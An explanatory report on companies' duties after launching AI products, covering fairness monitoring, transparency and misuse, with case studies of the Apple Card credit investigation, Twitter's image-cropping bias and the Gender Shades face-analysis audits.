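# Fairness, transparency and misuse duties for AI products after launch

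## Why some duties appear only after launch

Companies that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) products may have duties to treat groups of people fairly, explain how decisions were made, or stop users from using the product to harm others. They can meet some of these duties before release by testing the product and documenting its limits, but others arise only once people use it. For example, a lender owes an applicant an explanation only after refusing them, and it cannot find out whether its approvals favour men over women in practice until it has decided enough real applications from both.

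The duties fall on two kinds of company. A provider develops an AI system and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its own service or decisions, as a bank does when it assesses loan applications with a credit model it bought. One company can hold both roles. Under the European Union's AI Act, a deployer that heavily modifies a general-purpose model may also take on the provider's duties (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025, *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*).

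### What a test before release can show

A pre-release test covers only the inputs, groups and uses that the testers thought to include, though its results can be sound within those limits. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of automated driving, where a good record in particular weather, roads and traffic applies to those conditions, and any wider claim needs more evidence. Credit models have the same problem. *Risk, Data, Alignment* (2026) describes Kenyan start-ups that use the text messages on people's phones to score applicants with no credit bureau record, many of them young people and rural women. Such a lender can learn little about these applicants from good results on borrowers with ordinary credit histories.

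*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that a model's measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points depending on the test format.

A product can also pass its tests and still fail its users. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what care to seek. Some used one of three language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. A control group used their usual methods at home, mostly internet search. When the researchers gave the models the full scenario directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group did better than they did. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's opening message left out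 some of the relevant information. Exam-style questions about the same conditions did not predict the failure, and trials in which another model played the patient predicted it little better. The three models date from 2024, so the size of the gap may be different today, but the finding that the usual tests did not predict it is harder to set aside.

That failure already existed on launch day and could have been found. Bean and colleagues found it by recruiting ordinary people, and they recommend that companies do the same before release. Companies that say nobody could have known are therefore sometimes making a poor excuse. Other failures do not yet exist at launch, so no test before release could catch them.

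Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, studied fairness failures that develop over time. They trained three models on 2013 records from US veterans' hospitals to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, then tracked the models' performance through 2023. The records covered about 1.7 million operations in total. The pneumonia model became less accurate for both Black and White patients, but its accuracy fell further for Black patients, so the gap between the groups grew even though the model had not changed. Recalibrating the model helped both groups but did not remove the gap. The accuracy gap between women and men grew in all three models. Updating the models returned that gap to roughly its original size for readmission, slowed its growth for mortality and had no effect on it for pneumonia. However, a different measure of fairness between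 the sexes improved in the pneumonia model over the same years, and Davis and colleagues call the work exploratory.

A lender's decisions also shape its data, because it learns about repayment only from the people it approved. According to *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026), monitoring has to address such feedback, in which decisions change who gets an opportunity and whose outcomes enter later training.

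Users also change their behavior once a decision depends on it. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reports an experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya, using an app that imitated the digital lenders common there. The app predicted traits such as income from how a person used the phone, and it paid people whose phone use resembled that of, for example, a high earner. When participants could see the decision rule, the predictive performance of standard models fell by 23% on average. It fell by about 8% for a model that accounted in advance for how hard each habit is to fake. The experiment openly paid people to imitate someone else, which no lender does, so the 23% figure is not a forecast for real lending.

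People can adapt to an AI product without meaning to cheat. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) describes simulated hiring rounds in which a language model screened the résumés. Applicants who had used the same model to write their résumés were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than applicants with human-written ones. An employer that tested its screening tool on old résumés would have had no reason to look for this effect.

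### Who can see what

Providers know what data went into a system, what went wrong during development and how it scored on internal tests. Much of this stays inside the company, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review that governments commissioned. Deployers know their customers, their own decisions and often the outcomes. The vendor of a credit model may understand how the model weighs income but not know that one bank's staff routinely override it for old customers.

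In health care, *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) describes a division of labour in which developers track whether the system's behaviour drifts and the organisations that adopt it watch for harm in daily use. Both learn less when they don't share their data. The people affected by the system usually know least. In *Safe beyond sale*, Stein and Dunlop (2024) observed that people mostly cannot tell when an AI system has contributed to a decision about them.

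Raman and colleagues warn that this split lets providers and deployers blame each other when a product discriminates, since the cause may lie in the provider's model, the deployer's changes to it or the way staff use it. They want providers to disclose whom they supply, and deployers to collect information about users, including the social groups users belong to. They acknowledge that recording group membership can put some people, such as non-citizens, at risk of surveillance.

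*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) ranks the possible examiners of a system by their access to it. A company's own teams can inspect the model's internals, regulators may get partial or full access, and independent researchers and users can only enter inputs and observe the outputs. Yet users often run into behaviour that controlled tests miss, so they may well have the earliest evidence of it despite having the least access.

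### Fairness, transparency and misuse

Lawyers distinguish two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as sex or race. Disparate impact occurs when a rule that looks neutral produces an unjustified unequal outcome for a protected group. US credit law calls the test for disparate impact the "effects test". Which kind of discrimination the law forbids varies by country and field, and has changed over time.

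A hypothetical lender receives 1,000 applications from men and 1,000 from women. If it requires a higher income from women, that is disparate treatment, regardless of how many men and women it approves. Now suppose it never asks about sex but rejects anyone who has spent six months out of work in the past five years. More of the women have taken such breaks, and the lender approves 600 men and 420 women. The adverse impact ratio is the women's approval rate divided by the men's, here 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70.

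Whether the rule has a disparate impact depends on its justification as well as the ratio. If breaks in employment are a poor predictor of repayment, or if the lender could predict repayment just as well from something that excludes fewer women, the gap is unjustified and the rule has a disparate impact. The lender has a defence if the breaks strongly predict default and nothing else predicts it as well.

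The lender could replace the rule with a model that approves 80% of the applicants who would repay and 30% of those who would default, for men and women alike. At launch, 90% of each group would repay, so the model approves 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 30% = 75% of both, and the ratio of women's approval rate to men's is 1. A year later, layoffs hit a trade that employs mostly women, and only 70% of the women who apply would repay. The same model now approves 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 30% = 65% of women and still 75% of men, so the ratio drops to 0.87.

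*Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves in general that when outcome rates change within groups and nothing else does, some fairness measures stay the same (here the 80% and the 30%) while others can change. The lender now has to justify a gap that did not exist when it ran its tests.

Different people need different information about an AI product. A refused applicant wants to know why she was refused and what she could change. A regulator needs records and incident reports detailed enough to check the company's account of itself. The public, including journalists and researchers, mostly has to rely on published policies and summary figures. Companies often object that openness encourages people to game the system, and the Kenyan experiment partly supports them. It also suggests that a lender can reduce the harm from gaming a good deal by designing for disclosure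 from the start.

Misuse is the use of a product for a purpose that its provider forbids or that harms others. Unexpected use is any use the provider did not plan for, whether or not it is harmful. Using a photo editor to make a fake nude image of a classmate is misuse, while using it to restore a water-damaged wedding picture may be unexpected but harms no one. Unexpected use can also create a safety problem when no user has done anything wrong, as when people start asking a recipe chatbot about drug doses.

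### Where the duties come from

Of the sources of these duties, law is the one that carries penalties, and many legal duties apply only once a particular event happens after launch. A US lender that refuses credit must send the applicant an adverse action notice stating its reasons. When certain AI systems cause serious harm, the EU's AI Act requires the incident to be reported to an authority.

Companies also set duties for themselves by publishing acceptable use policies, documents that specify how a model should behave, and transparency reports about how they manage risk. These commitments can cover conduct that the law doesn't regulate, but the company can usually rewrite them. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds limited evidence on how well these work over the long term.

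Public pressure can change a product even without legal force. Raman and colleagues cite audits that exposed racial disparities in predictive policing systems. The outcry led to the suspension of those systems or to substantial changes in how police used them. They count only a handful of such examples, and well-known companies probably feel this pressure far more than obscure vendors of scoring software do. Public pressure can also prompt regulators to act. In 2019, a state regulator opened an inquiry into the Apple Card after accusations of sex bias spread on social media.

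### From signal to check

A complaint changes a product for good only if somebody carries it through a series of steps. With the invented lender and its rule about breaks in employment, they would run like this:

1. Signal: a customer reports that the lender refused her and approved her brother, whose finances are much the same.
2. Channel: the complaint reaches staff who can set it beside others like it, instead of ending as one closed ticket.
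3. Measurement: analysts compare approval rates for women and men across all recent applications.
4. Diagnosis: they trace the difference to the rule about breaks in employment.
5. Requirement: the lender writes down a condition that someone can check, for instance that no rule may stay if removing it would narrow the gap and leave predictions of default as good as before.
6. Fix: engineers take the rule out. Had a recent update caused the trouble, they might choose a rollback, which means withdrawing the update and restoring the earlier version.
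7. Check: analysts repeat the measurement on live decisions, and go on repeating it.

Real cases skip steps or return to earlier ones. The lender may measure no gap between groups and still find that nobody can explain the decision the customer complained about. The check is easy to skip once a fix has shipped, but Davis and colleagues found that some updates widened these gaps. The written requirement guards against the fault returning in the next version. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* therefore calls for findings from live use to feed back into requirements, training and later tests.

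In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) catalogue the difficulties practitioners face in monitoring AI systems after launch. They wrote it for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, after three workshops with more than 250 participants and a review of 87 papers. The paper does not measure how often each difficulty actually prevents monitoring.

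Participants said that they had no standards to monitor against and that it was often unclear what to do when they found an anomaly. A developer may not learn how customers use its model unless a deployer passes the information on, and privacy promises can prevent that. Vendors release new features faster than their customers can work out how to monitor them. Incentives often discourage monitoring and disclosure, because buyers may not pay extra for monitoring and a company that discloses its problems may expose itself to legal claims. Monitoring also takes computing power and skilled staff, and both are expensive.

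Fairness does not fit neatly into the six kinds of monitoring that Rao and colleagues distinguish. None has fairness in its name, and one participant's question about how to tell whether certain groups suffer a disproportionate share of adverse events appears under "large-scale impacts". The correct answers that analysts need for comparison also tend to arrive late or never. A lender, for example, can wait years to learn that a loan has gone bad.

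It is still unclear who should do the monitoring. One participant asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" When a bank buys a credit model, the bank has the record of refusals but the vendor can change the model, so the answer may depend on what their contract says about sharing the records or the means to change the model.

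## How public criticism changed a credit card: the Apple Card

The Apple Card is a US credit card that Apple and the bank Goldman Sachs launched in August 2019. Apple designed the advertising and the iPhone screens that customers use. Goldman set the credit policy, decided who got a card and with what limit, and ran customer service. The advertisements nevertheless described the card as "created by Apple, not a bank". Within three months, customers were accusing Goldman of giving women worse terms than men. The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated and found no unlawful discrimination, but it found that the bank had served customers badly and explained too little. Its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) is the fullest public account of the case.

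### The complaint

iPhone owners could apply in an app and start spending within minutes. Millions of Americans applied in the first few months, hundreds of thousands of them in New York. On 7 November 2019 David Heinemeier Hansson, a software developer, began a series of tweets about his wife's card. Goldman had offered him a credit limit 20 times higher than hers, though the couple filed joint tax returns and lived in a community property state, where spouses jointly own what they acquire while married. He blamed sex discrimination and a "black box" algorithm.

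Four days later, his wife, Jamie Heinemeier Hansson (2019), published her own account, *About the Apple Card*. She wrote that her credit score was higher than her husband's, that she had held credit in the US for far longer and that she had never paid late. When she asked about the limit, staff told her "It's just the algorithm" and "It's just your credit score." Telford (2019) reported in *Apple Card algorithm sparks gender bias allegations against Goldman Sachs* that the couple's efforts led to a formal internal complaint, but that representatives kept citing the algorithm as their reason for ruling out discrimination. Goldman also made new cardholders wait six months before they could ask for a higher limit.

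Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak replied that his limit was ten times his wife's, and dozens of other people described similar experiences. Two days after the first tweet, the head of the New York department announced an inquiry. Goldman answered the next day that it judged each applicant on individual income and creditworthiness. MacRumors (2019) reported a second statement, in which Carey Halio, the head of Goldman's retail bank, added that the bank did not know applicants' gender or marital status and invited customers with limits lower than they expected to ask for a re-evaluation.

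Goldman raised both women's limits to match their husbands' within days of the complaints. It also dropped the six-month wait for appeals, which mattered more because the higher limits helped only two well-known households. Heinemeier Hansson herself objected to the special treatment. A manager who knew about the tweets had told her of the increase "without any real explanation", and she saw this as another case of rich people getting their way.

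Halio's statement reasonably answered a charge of disparate treatment, because it is hard to apply a harsher rule to women without knowing which applicants are women, but it did not answer a charge of disparate impact. Fortune (2019) pointed out that a lender that looks at individual income may penalise the lower earner in a wealthy household, and that people whose accounts are in a relative's name have little credit history of their own. Both factors could work against married women even if the bank never asked about sex or marriage. Checking whether they had done so required the bank's data.

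### What the regulator examined

The department had the power to get that data. Its staff read several thousand pages of records and written answers from the two companies, met representatives of both, and interviewed witnesses and applicants who had complained. Its statistical unit then analysed Goldman's decisions on nearly 400,000 New York applicants between the card's launch and the first complaints. The results therefore describe the card before Goldman began changing its practices.

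The analysts used regression, which estimates how an outcome varies with several factors at once, to test whether sex still made a difference between applicants who were alike in factors such as income, debt and credit history. The department found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. It also looked for a policy of lower limits for women, or signs that the bank deliberately judged women by a different standard, and found neither.

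The department also asked Goldman to explain its decision on each person who had complained to it of discrimination. The bank could name the factors behind every decision, such as credit score, debt, income or missed payments, and the decisions appeared to follow its credit policy. The department announced its findings on 23 March 2021, according to the law firm Goodwin's note *New York DFS Finds Credit Card Underwriter Not in Violation of ECOA* (2021).

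This is much better evidence than a collection of tweets, but outsiders cannot check it. The department did not publish the factors it held constant or the size of any difference that remained. It also did not explain how its analysts knew applicants' sex, which Goldman said it did not know when people applied. The couple whose complaint started the affair were probably not in the sample, because they lived in a community property state and New York is not one. The result is still relevant to their case if Goldman used the same model nationwide, which seems likely.

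### The failure that the complaint exposed

The New York State Department of Financial Services criticized what Goldman told its customers. The bank could explain every disputed decision when a regulator asked, but customers who asked heard about the algorithm. The department noted that the US duty to explain refusals did not cover the amount or terms of credit that a lender granted. A customer who received a card with a very low limit therefore had no legal right to an explanation.

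The department thought a quicker way to review credit terms would have made customers feel more fairly treated. It wrote that Goldman "seemed unprepared" for a complex model to produce results that surprised people, and that internal deadlines and pressure to launch by a set date had made matters worse. The contract between the companies added to that pressure. Apple could seek $25 million for each 90-day delay that Goldman caused, according to a later *Consent Order* (2024) against the bank from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that enforces consumer finance law.

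David Heinemeier Hansson had claimed that the algorithm discriminated against women and that nobody could tell him how it worked. The investigation did not support the claim of discrimination, but it largely confirmed the second claim. If Goldman had treated the affair only as an accusation of bias, it could have produced its statistics, declared itself cleared and left its customers as confused as before.

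Explanations are useful even when a lender has followed its policy, because the lender's data may be wrong. The department cited a 2013 Federal Trade Commission report that found 5% of consumers had errors in their credit reports serious enough to raise their cost of borrowing. A customer who learns that a missed payment lowered her limit can check whether she missed it, but she can't check anything if she is told only that "it's just the algorithm."

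### Why spouses can get different limits

Many of the people who complained believed that couples who share their money should get the same terms. But US lenders look at individual credit files, and marriage does not merge them. If a husband and wife pay their mortgage from a joint account but only he signed the loan, the payments build only his credit history.

The department found differences like this among the couples who complained. Sometimes only one spouse's name was on the mortgage, or one had several cards and a line of credit while the other had a single card. Lenders treat a long record with several kinds of debt as evidence that a person can manage more. Someone with one card may therefore get worse terms even if she has always paid it off in full.

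Reported income can differ too. A lender may count only an applicant's own resources, or include money she can reasonably expect to use. The Apple Card form asked for "all sources of income", including income from someone else, such as a spouse. Two people in the same household could therefore give different figures if only one noticed that instruction.

The card's design gave couples more reason to compare credit limits. Many credit cards let the account holder add an authorised user, who can spend on the account without a credit check, but the Apple Card did not. Spouses who both wanted the card had to apply separately, and the bank set a limit for each of them.

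None of this obviously explains Jamie Heinemeier Hansson's limit, given the long history and high score she described. She and Goldman may have been looking at different scores. Several companies calculate credit scores, using different formulas and data, and Apple now warns applicants that a score from a service such as Credit Karma may differ from the one used for the card. This is a guess, because the department did not explain her limit in its report.

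### What Apple and Goldman changed

The companies did not publish written requirements for their changes, but each change implies a condition that someone could check. The last column below lists these conditions.

| Criticism | Change | Condition to check |
|---|---|---|
| Customers had to wait six months to appeal | Goldman dropped the wait in November 2019 | A new customer can contest a credit decision at once |
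| Customers could not learn how Goldman set their terms | Apple's website listed the data that Goldman uses | The list matches the data that the model uses |
| Refused applicants had little guidance on how to qualify | The companies launched Path to Apple Card in June 2020 | People who complete their steps get a card |
| Couples could not share an account | Apple announced Apple Card Family in April 2021 | Both owners build a credit history from the account |

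The appeals change was the quickest, and the department took its speed as proof that Goldman could have reviewed limits sooner. It is less clear how much of the change has lasted. In 2026, Apple's page *Designed to support your financial health* said that customers could request a higher limit after "as little as four months". A separate Apple support page advised people with new accounts to wait six months or more, so that Goldman would have enough information to judge them. Goldman may still treat a request for more credit after a record of good payments differently from an appeal against the first limit. But neither page mentions such an appeal, so a customer who wants one would have trouble finding out that it exists.

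The website lists the kinds of data that Goldman considers, including records from the credit bureau TransUnion, utility payments, reported income and the money left over after monthly debts. This is an improvement on "the algorithm" as an explanation, but it doesn't tell a particular customer why her limit is $1,000, because it doesn't give the weight of each factor or her own results. When Goldman refuses a customer's request for a higher limit, it emails her a more personal explanation with the reasons.

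Path to Apple Card grew out of discussions between Goldman and the department during the investigation. MacRumors' *Apple Launches 'Path to Apple Card' Program to Help Declined Applicants* (2020) described it at launch as a voluntary programme of up to four months for people whose applications Goldman had refused. Participants learned why they had been refused and what steps to take, such as paying off overdue balances. By March 2021 more than 70,000 people had enrolled and Goldman had approved nearly 5,000 of them, about 7%. The department expected nearly a third of applicants to be approved in the following weeks. Because the first participants were only then finishing the programme, 7% understates its eventual success rate.

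Those figures also don't measure how many people the programme helped, because some participants would have paid down their debts and qualified anyway. The department did not break the figures down by sex. Goldman chooses whom to invite, and Apple says the bank picks people it thinks could qualify after completing the steps. Most importantly, the programme is for people Goldman refused, so it would not have helped Jamie Heinemeier Hansson, who already had a card.

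Apple Card Family came closer to addressing the cause of the spouses' complaints. It lets two people own one account, combine their credit limits and build credit histories from the same payments. Apple (2021) acknowledged when announcing it that only the main account holder builds a strong credit history on an ordinary shared card. Goldman still decides whether each co-owner qualifies. Each co-owner is liable for the whole balance, which is a serious risk for anyone whose partner is bad with money.

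### What "no discrimination" leaves open

The department compared people with equivalent credit characteristics. A lender can pass that comparison and still give women as a group much less credit. For example, a lender might give a $10,000 limit to anyone with a long credit file and a $3,000 limit to anyone with a short one. If 70% of the men and 50% of the women have long files, the average limit would be 0.7 × $10,000 + 0.3 × $3,000 = $7,900 for men and 0.5 × $10,000 + 0.5 × $3,000 = $6,500 for women, about 18% less.

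A regression that holds file length constant would correctly show no effect of sex here, because the lender treats a woman with a long file exactly like a man with one. It would not show why fewer women have long files, or whether the lender should rely on file length so heavily. The department did not publish average limits for male and female Apple Card holders, so the public does not know whether they differed.

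The New York State Department of Financial Services warned that the income, assets and credit history that lenders may lawfully consider often reflect the country's long history of racial and gender discrimination. Before Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in the 1970s, lenders typically made women find a male co-signer. The department gave the example of payday loans, which are small, high-cost loans. Payday lenders do not usually report loans that customers repay, but unpaid ones often appear in credit reports. A borrower with no access to a mainstream bank can therefore repay her loans reliably without improving her credit history. Lenders also test new models on past lending data, which can carry old bias into new products.

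Almost everyone who complained to the department after the tweets did so because they had succeeded in getting credit before and were surprised by the Apple Card decision. People who are used to being refused have less reason to find another refusal suspicious. Public complaints like these, an example of what researchers call everyday algorithm auditing, may therefore miss the people a lender treats worst.

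Goldman tried to reach applicants with little or no credit history. In the months after launch, it offered a second assessment to some applicants it would otherwise have refused. This assessment used their past purchases of Apple devices and the payment methods they had on file with Apple. Those approved this way got a credit limit of at most $2,500. Goldman ended the experiment after concluding that the data did not make its decisions more accurate.

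### The later failure to handle disputes

While the New York department was examining how Goldman granted credit, the card's process for handling disputed transactions was failing. Cardholders may dispute a transaction because, for instance, they did not make the purchase or the goods never came. Federal rules give the bank 30 days to acknowledge a valid notice of a billing error. The bank must investigate and send its decision within two billing cycles, and in any case within 90 days.

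Four days before the launch, Goldman's board heard that an outside review had found no significant obstacles but that the disputes system was "not fully ready". The CFPB found that between August 2019 and at least December 2021 the bank was late sending, or never sent, about 157,000 acknowledgements and about 145,000 decisions. In tens of thousands of cases it held customers liable for charges they said they had not authorised, without first conducting a reasonable investigation. It also made hundreds of negative reports to credit bureaus about sums still in dispute. Lenders use credit bureau data to help set limits, so a badly handled complaint about one purchase could hurt a customer's chances of getting credit elsewhere.

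Apple's part in the failure began when it added a second form to the dispute process. Customers could dispute a charge by tapping "Report an Issue" on their phones and sending a short message. On 25 June 2020, four days before the launch of Path to Apple Card, Apple began sending some of these customers a link to the new form. If they did not complete it, Apple did not pass the dispute to Goldman. The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2024) against Apple reports that tens of thousands of disputes were lost this way. Neither company contacted those customers again or told them that their disputes would not be investigated unless they completed the form.

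The department wrote in March 2021 that the companies had taken steps to fix their customer service failings, but Apple went on losing disputes in this way until at least July. The department was investigating lending discrimination and had no particular reason to test the disputes system, but fixing one complaint channel is little evidence that the others work. Staff reading the disputes that reached Goldman could not have noticed the missing ones, so someone had to compare how many disputes customers started against how many arrived.

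The CFPB issued both orders in October 2024, and they also covered misleading marketing of instalment plans for Apple devices. The companies consented without admitting or denying the findings. Goldman had to pay $19.8 million in redress and a $45 million penalty, according to the CFPB's case summary, *Goldman Sachs Bank USA*. Apple had to pay a $25 million penalty. The orders also set conditions that an examiner could check. Both companies had to test for compliance before materially changing how they handle disputes. Such testing might have caught the problem with the second form. If Goldman failed to acknowledge a billing dispute on time, it had to credit the customer with the full disputed amount.

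The CFPB ended its consent order against Apple on 22 September 2025, less than a year after issuing it, and waived any alleged non-compliance (*Order Terminating the Consent Order*, 2025). Apple had already paid its penalty, but the agency's monitoring should have continued for several more years, according to Bloomberg Government's *Apple, US Bank Latest to Exit CFPB Enforcement Actions Early* (2025). In July 2026 the CFPB's docket for Goldman showed no such termination.

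In January 2026, TidBITS's *Apple Card Moving from Goldman Sachs to JPMorgan Chase* (2026) reported the card's planned change of bank. The order against Goldman generally binds its successors, but it exempts them from the duty to test changes in dispute handling and from the automatic credit for late acknowledgements. Even if JPMorgan Chase counts as a successor, cardholders may lose those two protections when the card moves.

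## How users and outside researchers find unfair behaviour

The Heinemeier Hanssons suspected the Apple Card of bias because they could compare two credit limits within one household. In everyday algorithm auditing like theirs, users notice harmful behaviour in a product, test it and publicise what they find. In external audits, experts from outside the company that makes or runs a product test it systematically. Users often find problems that no expert thought to test for, but they can rarely collect enough cases to tell a pattern from a coincidence.

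### How an everyday audit works

*Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) collects 15 cases, including the Apple Card, and identifies the stages such audits tend to go through. Most begin by accident, as when a computer engineer noticed that Google Translate turned the Persian for "condolences" into "congratulations" in messages to people from certain countries, such as Lebanon.

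The user then tells other people, usually on social media, and some of them try the product themselves. In the Google Translate case, people tried their own examples and found the same error for several other countries. People also propose explanations of how the software works and change one thing at a time to test them. These explanations are often wrong, but they can still suggest useful tests.

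Finally, users seek a remedy. They may complain to the company, go to the press, sue, or try to fix the problem themselves. TikTok users who found that the app was suppressing videos by LGBTQ+ people and people of colour deliberately watched and commented on those videos so that the app would show them to more people. A company's fix may not last. Google announced in 2020 that its translator no longer assigned stereotyped genders to professions, but in 2021 users found the problem again in other languages.

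How much evidence users need to show unfair behaviour depends on the fault. When Google Photos labelled a photo of Black people "gorillas", one screenshot was enough, because the app should never do that. The researcher Latanya Sweeney saw an advert for arrest records when she searched for her name, but she had to search for many other names to learn whether Google showed such adverts more often for names that sound Black.

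Proving that a lender is unfair nearly always requires comparing applicants. Suppose a lender, like the invented one with the rule about breaks in employment, approves 60% of the men who apply and 42% of the women. If ten male and ten female applicants compared their results, the women would have at least as many approvals as the men about 27% of the time, and the group would see no sign of bias.

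Users can find problems that professional testers miss. Shen and colleagues mention a product team that spent months looking for gender and racial bias in its image-captioning system. The team learned only after launch that the system labelled mosques and synagogues as churches.

### How people decide what is unfair

*Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing* (DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues, 2022) studied how 23 users searched for bias. Each participant first looked for harmful results in Google Images while thinking aloud. They then spent 14 days recording possible cases in a diary, and some later met in workshops to discuss a selection of the reports.

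The diaries produced 160 reports, 74 from everyday use and 86 from deliberate searching. Participants relied heavily on their own experience. One who described herself as plus-size noticed that the pictures for "group of people" lacked larger bodies, and a bisexual participant noticed that the wedding photos lacked couples of women. Testers with similar backgrounds to one another would probably overlook some of these omissions.

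Participants often disagreed about the same search. Looking at results for "beautiful woman", one thought every race was represented, while another saw nobody with a different skin tone. They also disagreed about whether results should match the world as it is. One thought it fair for a search for "professor" to show mostly white men if most professors are white men. Another objected that real figures can reflect bias, citing arrests of African Americans. More measurement will not settle that dispute, because the company must decide what its product should show. A few participants used the search results as evidence of what the world is like, which makes it circular to then judge the results by comparing them with the world.

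Only 77 of the 160 reports described something as both harmful and caused by an algorithm. In the workshops, people often lacked the facts to judge a case. One group wanted to know whether a user's search history or advertising settings could explain a set of YouTube recommendations. DeVos and colleagues asked participants to look for bias and paid them $5 a report, up to $30, so the study does not show how often people notice bias unprompted.

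### Twitter's photo cropping

In 2018 Twitter, the social network now called X, began cropping photo previews with a saliency model, which predicts where people will look first. The model's developers had trained it on recordings of eye movements. The model scored each point on a grid laid over the photo, and the software cropped the photo around the highest-scoring point.

In September 2020 the researcher Colin Madland tweeted a screenshot of a video call to show that Zoom had failed to recognise his Black colleague's face. Twitter's preview showed only Madland, who has lighter skin. He swapped the two sides of the picture and got the same result. Thousands of people joined the discussion. One user placed the politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends of a long image, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was on. Someone suggested that the colour of their ties,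 red for McConnell and blue for Obama, explained the result, but the preview still showed McConnell with the ties swapped. Other users tried different backgrounds, cartoon characters and dogs.

Twitter tested its image-cropping model for bias before launch. According to the company's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020), staff placed two faces in one image and recorded which face contained the model's highest score. They repeated this 200 times for each pair of groups, such as white and Black or male and female, and found no bias. The company conceded that it should have published the method at the time so that outsiders could repeat the test.

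Three Twitter employees then ran a larger one. Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), in *Image Cropping on Twitter*, paired celebrity photos at random, 10,000 times for each pair of groups. If the model treated two groups equally, it would choose each about 50% of the time. Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) gives the differences from that even split:

| Comparison | Group the crop favoured | Difference from 50% |
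|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Women | 8 points |
| White and Black people | White people | 4 points |
| White and Black women | White women | 7 points |
| White and Black men | White men | 2 points |

The margin of error for comparisons between subgroups was about one point. The users were therefore right about racial bias, though it was much weaker than the McConnell pictures suggested. Users had also posted examples of the crop favouring men over women, but the larger test found that it favoured women.

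The small number of trials is a likelier reason that the test before launch failed than the one Shen and colleagues give, which is that people used the product in ways the team had not anticipated. With 200 trials, chance alone can shift the result by about 7 points either way, so the test would have detected a true split of 54 to 46 only about one time in five. Shen and colleagues' explanation seems doubtful because the test put two faces in one image, which is very close to what users posted.

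The choice of photos also matters. One user ran 92 trials with portraits on a plain white background and found that the crop favoured Black faces. Yee and colleagues tentatively suggest that the model responds to contrast, because lighter skin stands out against the dark backgrounds in many of the celebrity photos, and a white background would reverse the effect.

The cropping software also had a design fault that could make a small bias worse. It always cropped around the highest score, so if one face scored slightly above another, the preview centred on that face every time anyone posted the picture. Choosing the crop at random in proportion to the scores would have reduced this effect, but it would also have made previews unpredictable.

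Yee and colleagues argued that adjusting Twitter's model to crop all groups at equal rates would not be enough. Equal rates do not measure what a particular crop means to the people in it, and users would still have no say in how they appeared. Twitter accepted this argument and concluded that cropping "is a decision best made by people". In March 2021 it began testing uncropped previews, and in May it gave everyone using its phone apps uncropped previews of photos with standard proportions. Users could then see before posting how their pictures would look.

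### The bias bounty

Software companies often pay outsiders who report security flaws, an arrangement known as a bug bounty. On 30 July 2021 Twitter opened a similar contest to find bias in its cropping model. It awarded $7,000 in prizes (Tech Brew, *Twitter just led the first-ever "bug bounty" for AI bias*, 2021).

The entrants looked beyond race and sex. Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* describes a winning entry which showed that the model favoured slimmer, younger and more feminine faces with lighter skin. The runner-up found that the model rarely picked out people with white hair in group photos, and also examined photos that included people with disabilities. Another entrant showed that it favoured English over Arabic script in memes. Some successful entrants had no expertise in machine learning.

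Judging the entries was the hardest part for Twitter. The staff needed a scoring system precise enough to compare entries but broad enough to cover kinds of harm they had not thought of. They assigned different points to different types of harm and asked entrants to submit code and explain why their approach was relevant. Twitter planned to use the same scoring system to assess its other models.

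By the time of the contest, Twitter had removed the crop from most phone previews, so the findings could do little more for its users. They were more useful to other companies with saliency models. Twitter traced the biases partly to its training data, which it described as open source. But *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*, a study by outside researchers, points out that an earlier company blog post also mentioned third-party data. So outsiders could not be sure they had everything they needed to check Twitter's explanation.

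In *Twitter's algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward*, Kayser-Bril found Twitter's contest interesting but thought it mostly showed how weak regulators were. Twitter chose the product, wrote the rules and could have declined to hold the contest. A lender whose model had attracted complaints would have much less reason to invite outsiders to examine it.

### Gender Shades and the effect of naming companies

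A problem noticed in everyday use can lead to an expert audit. Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist, needed face analysis software for an engineering project, but it did not detect her face unless she wore a white mask. She and Timnit Gebru later tested three commercial products, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, that classified people's gender from photos. *Gender Shades* (2018) used photos of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, so it included many lighter-skinned and many darker-skinned faces. The products misclassified at most 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men, but up to 34.7% of the darker-skinned women.

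Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and published the results as *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They added two companies that the original study had not named, Amazon and Kairos. The error rates for darker-skinned women were as follows:

| Company | Named in *Gender Shades* | First audit | Re-audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
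| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

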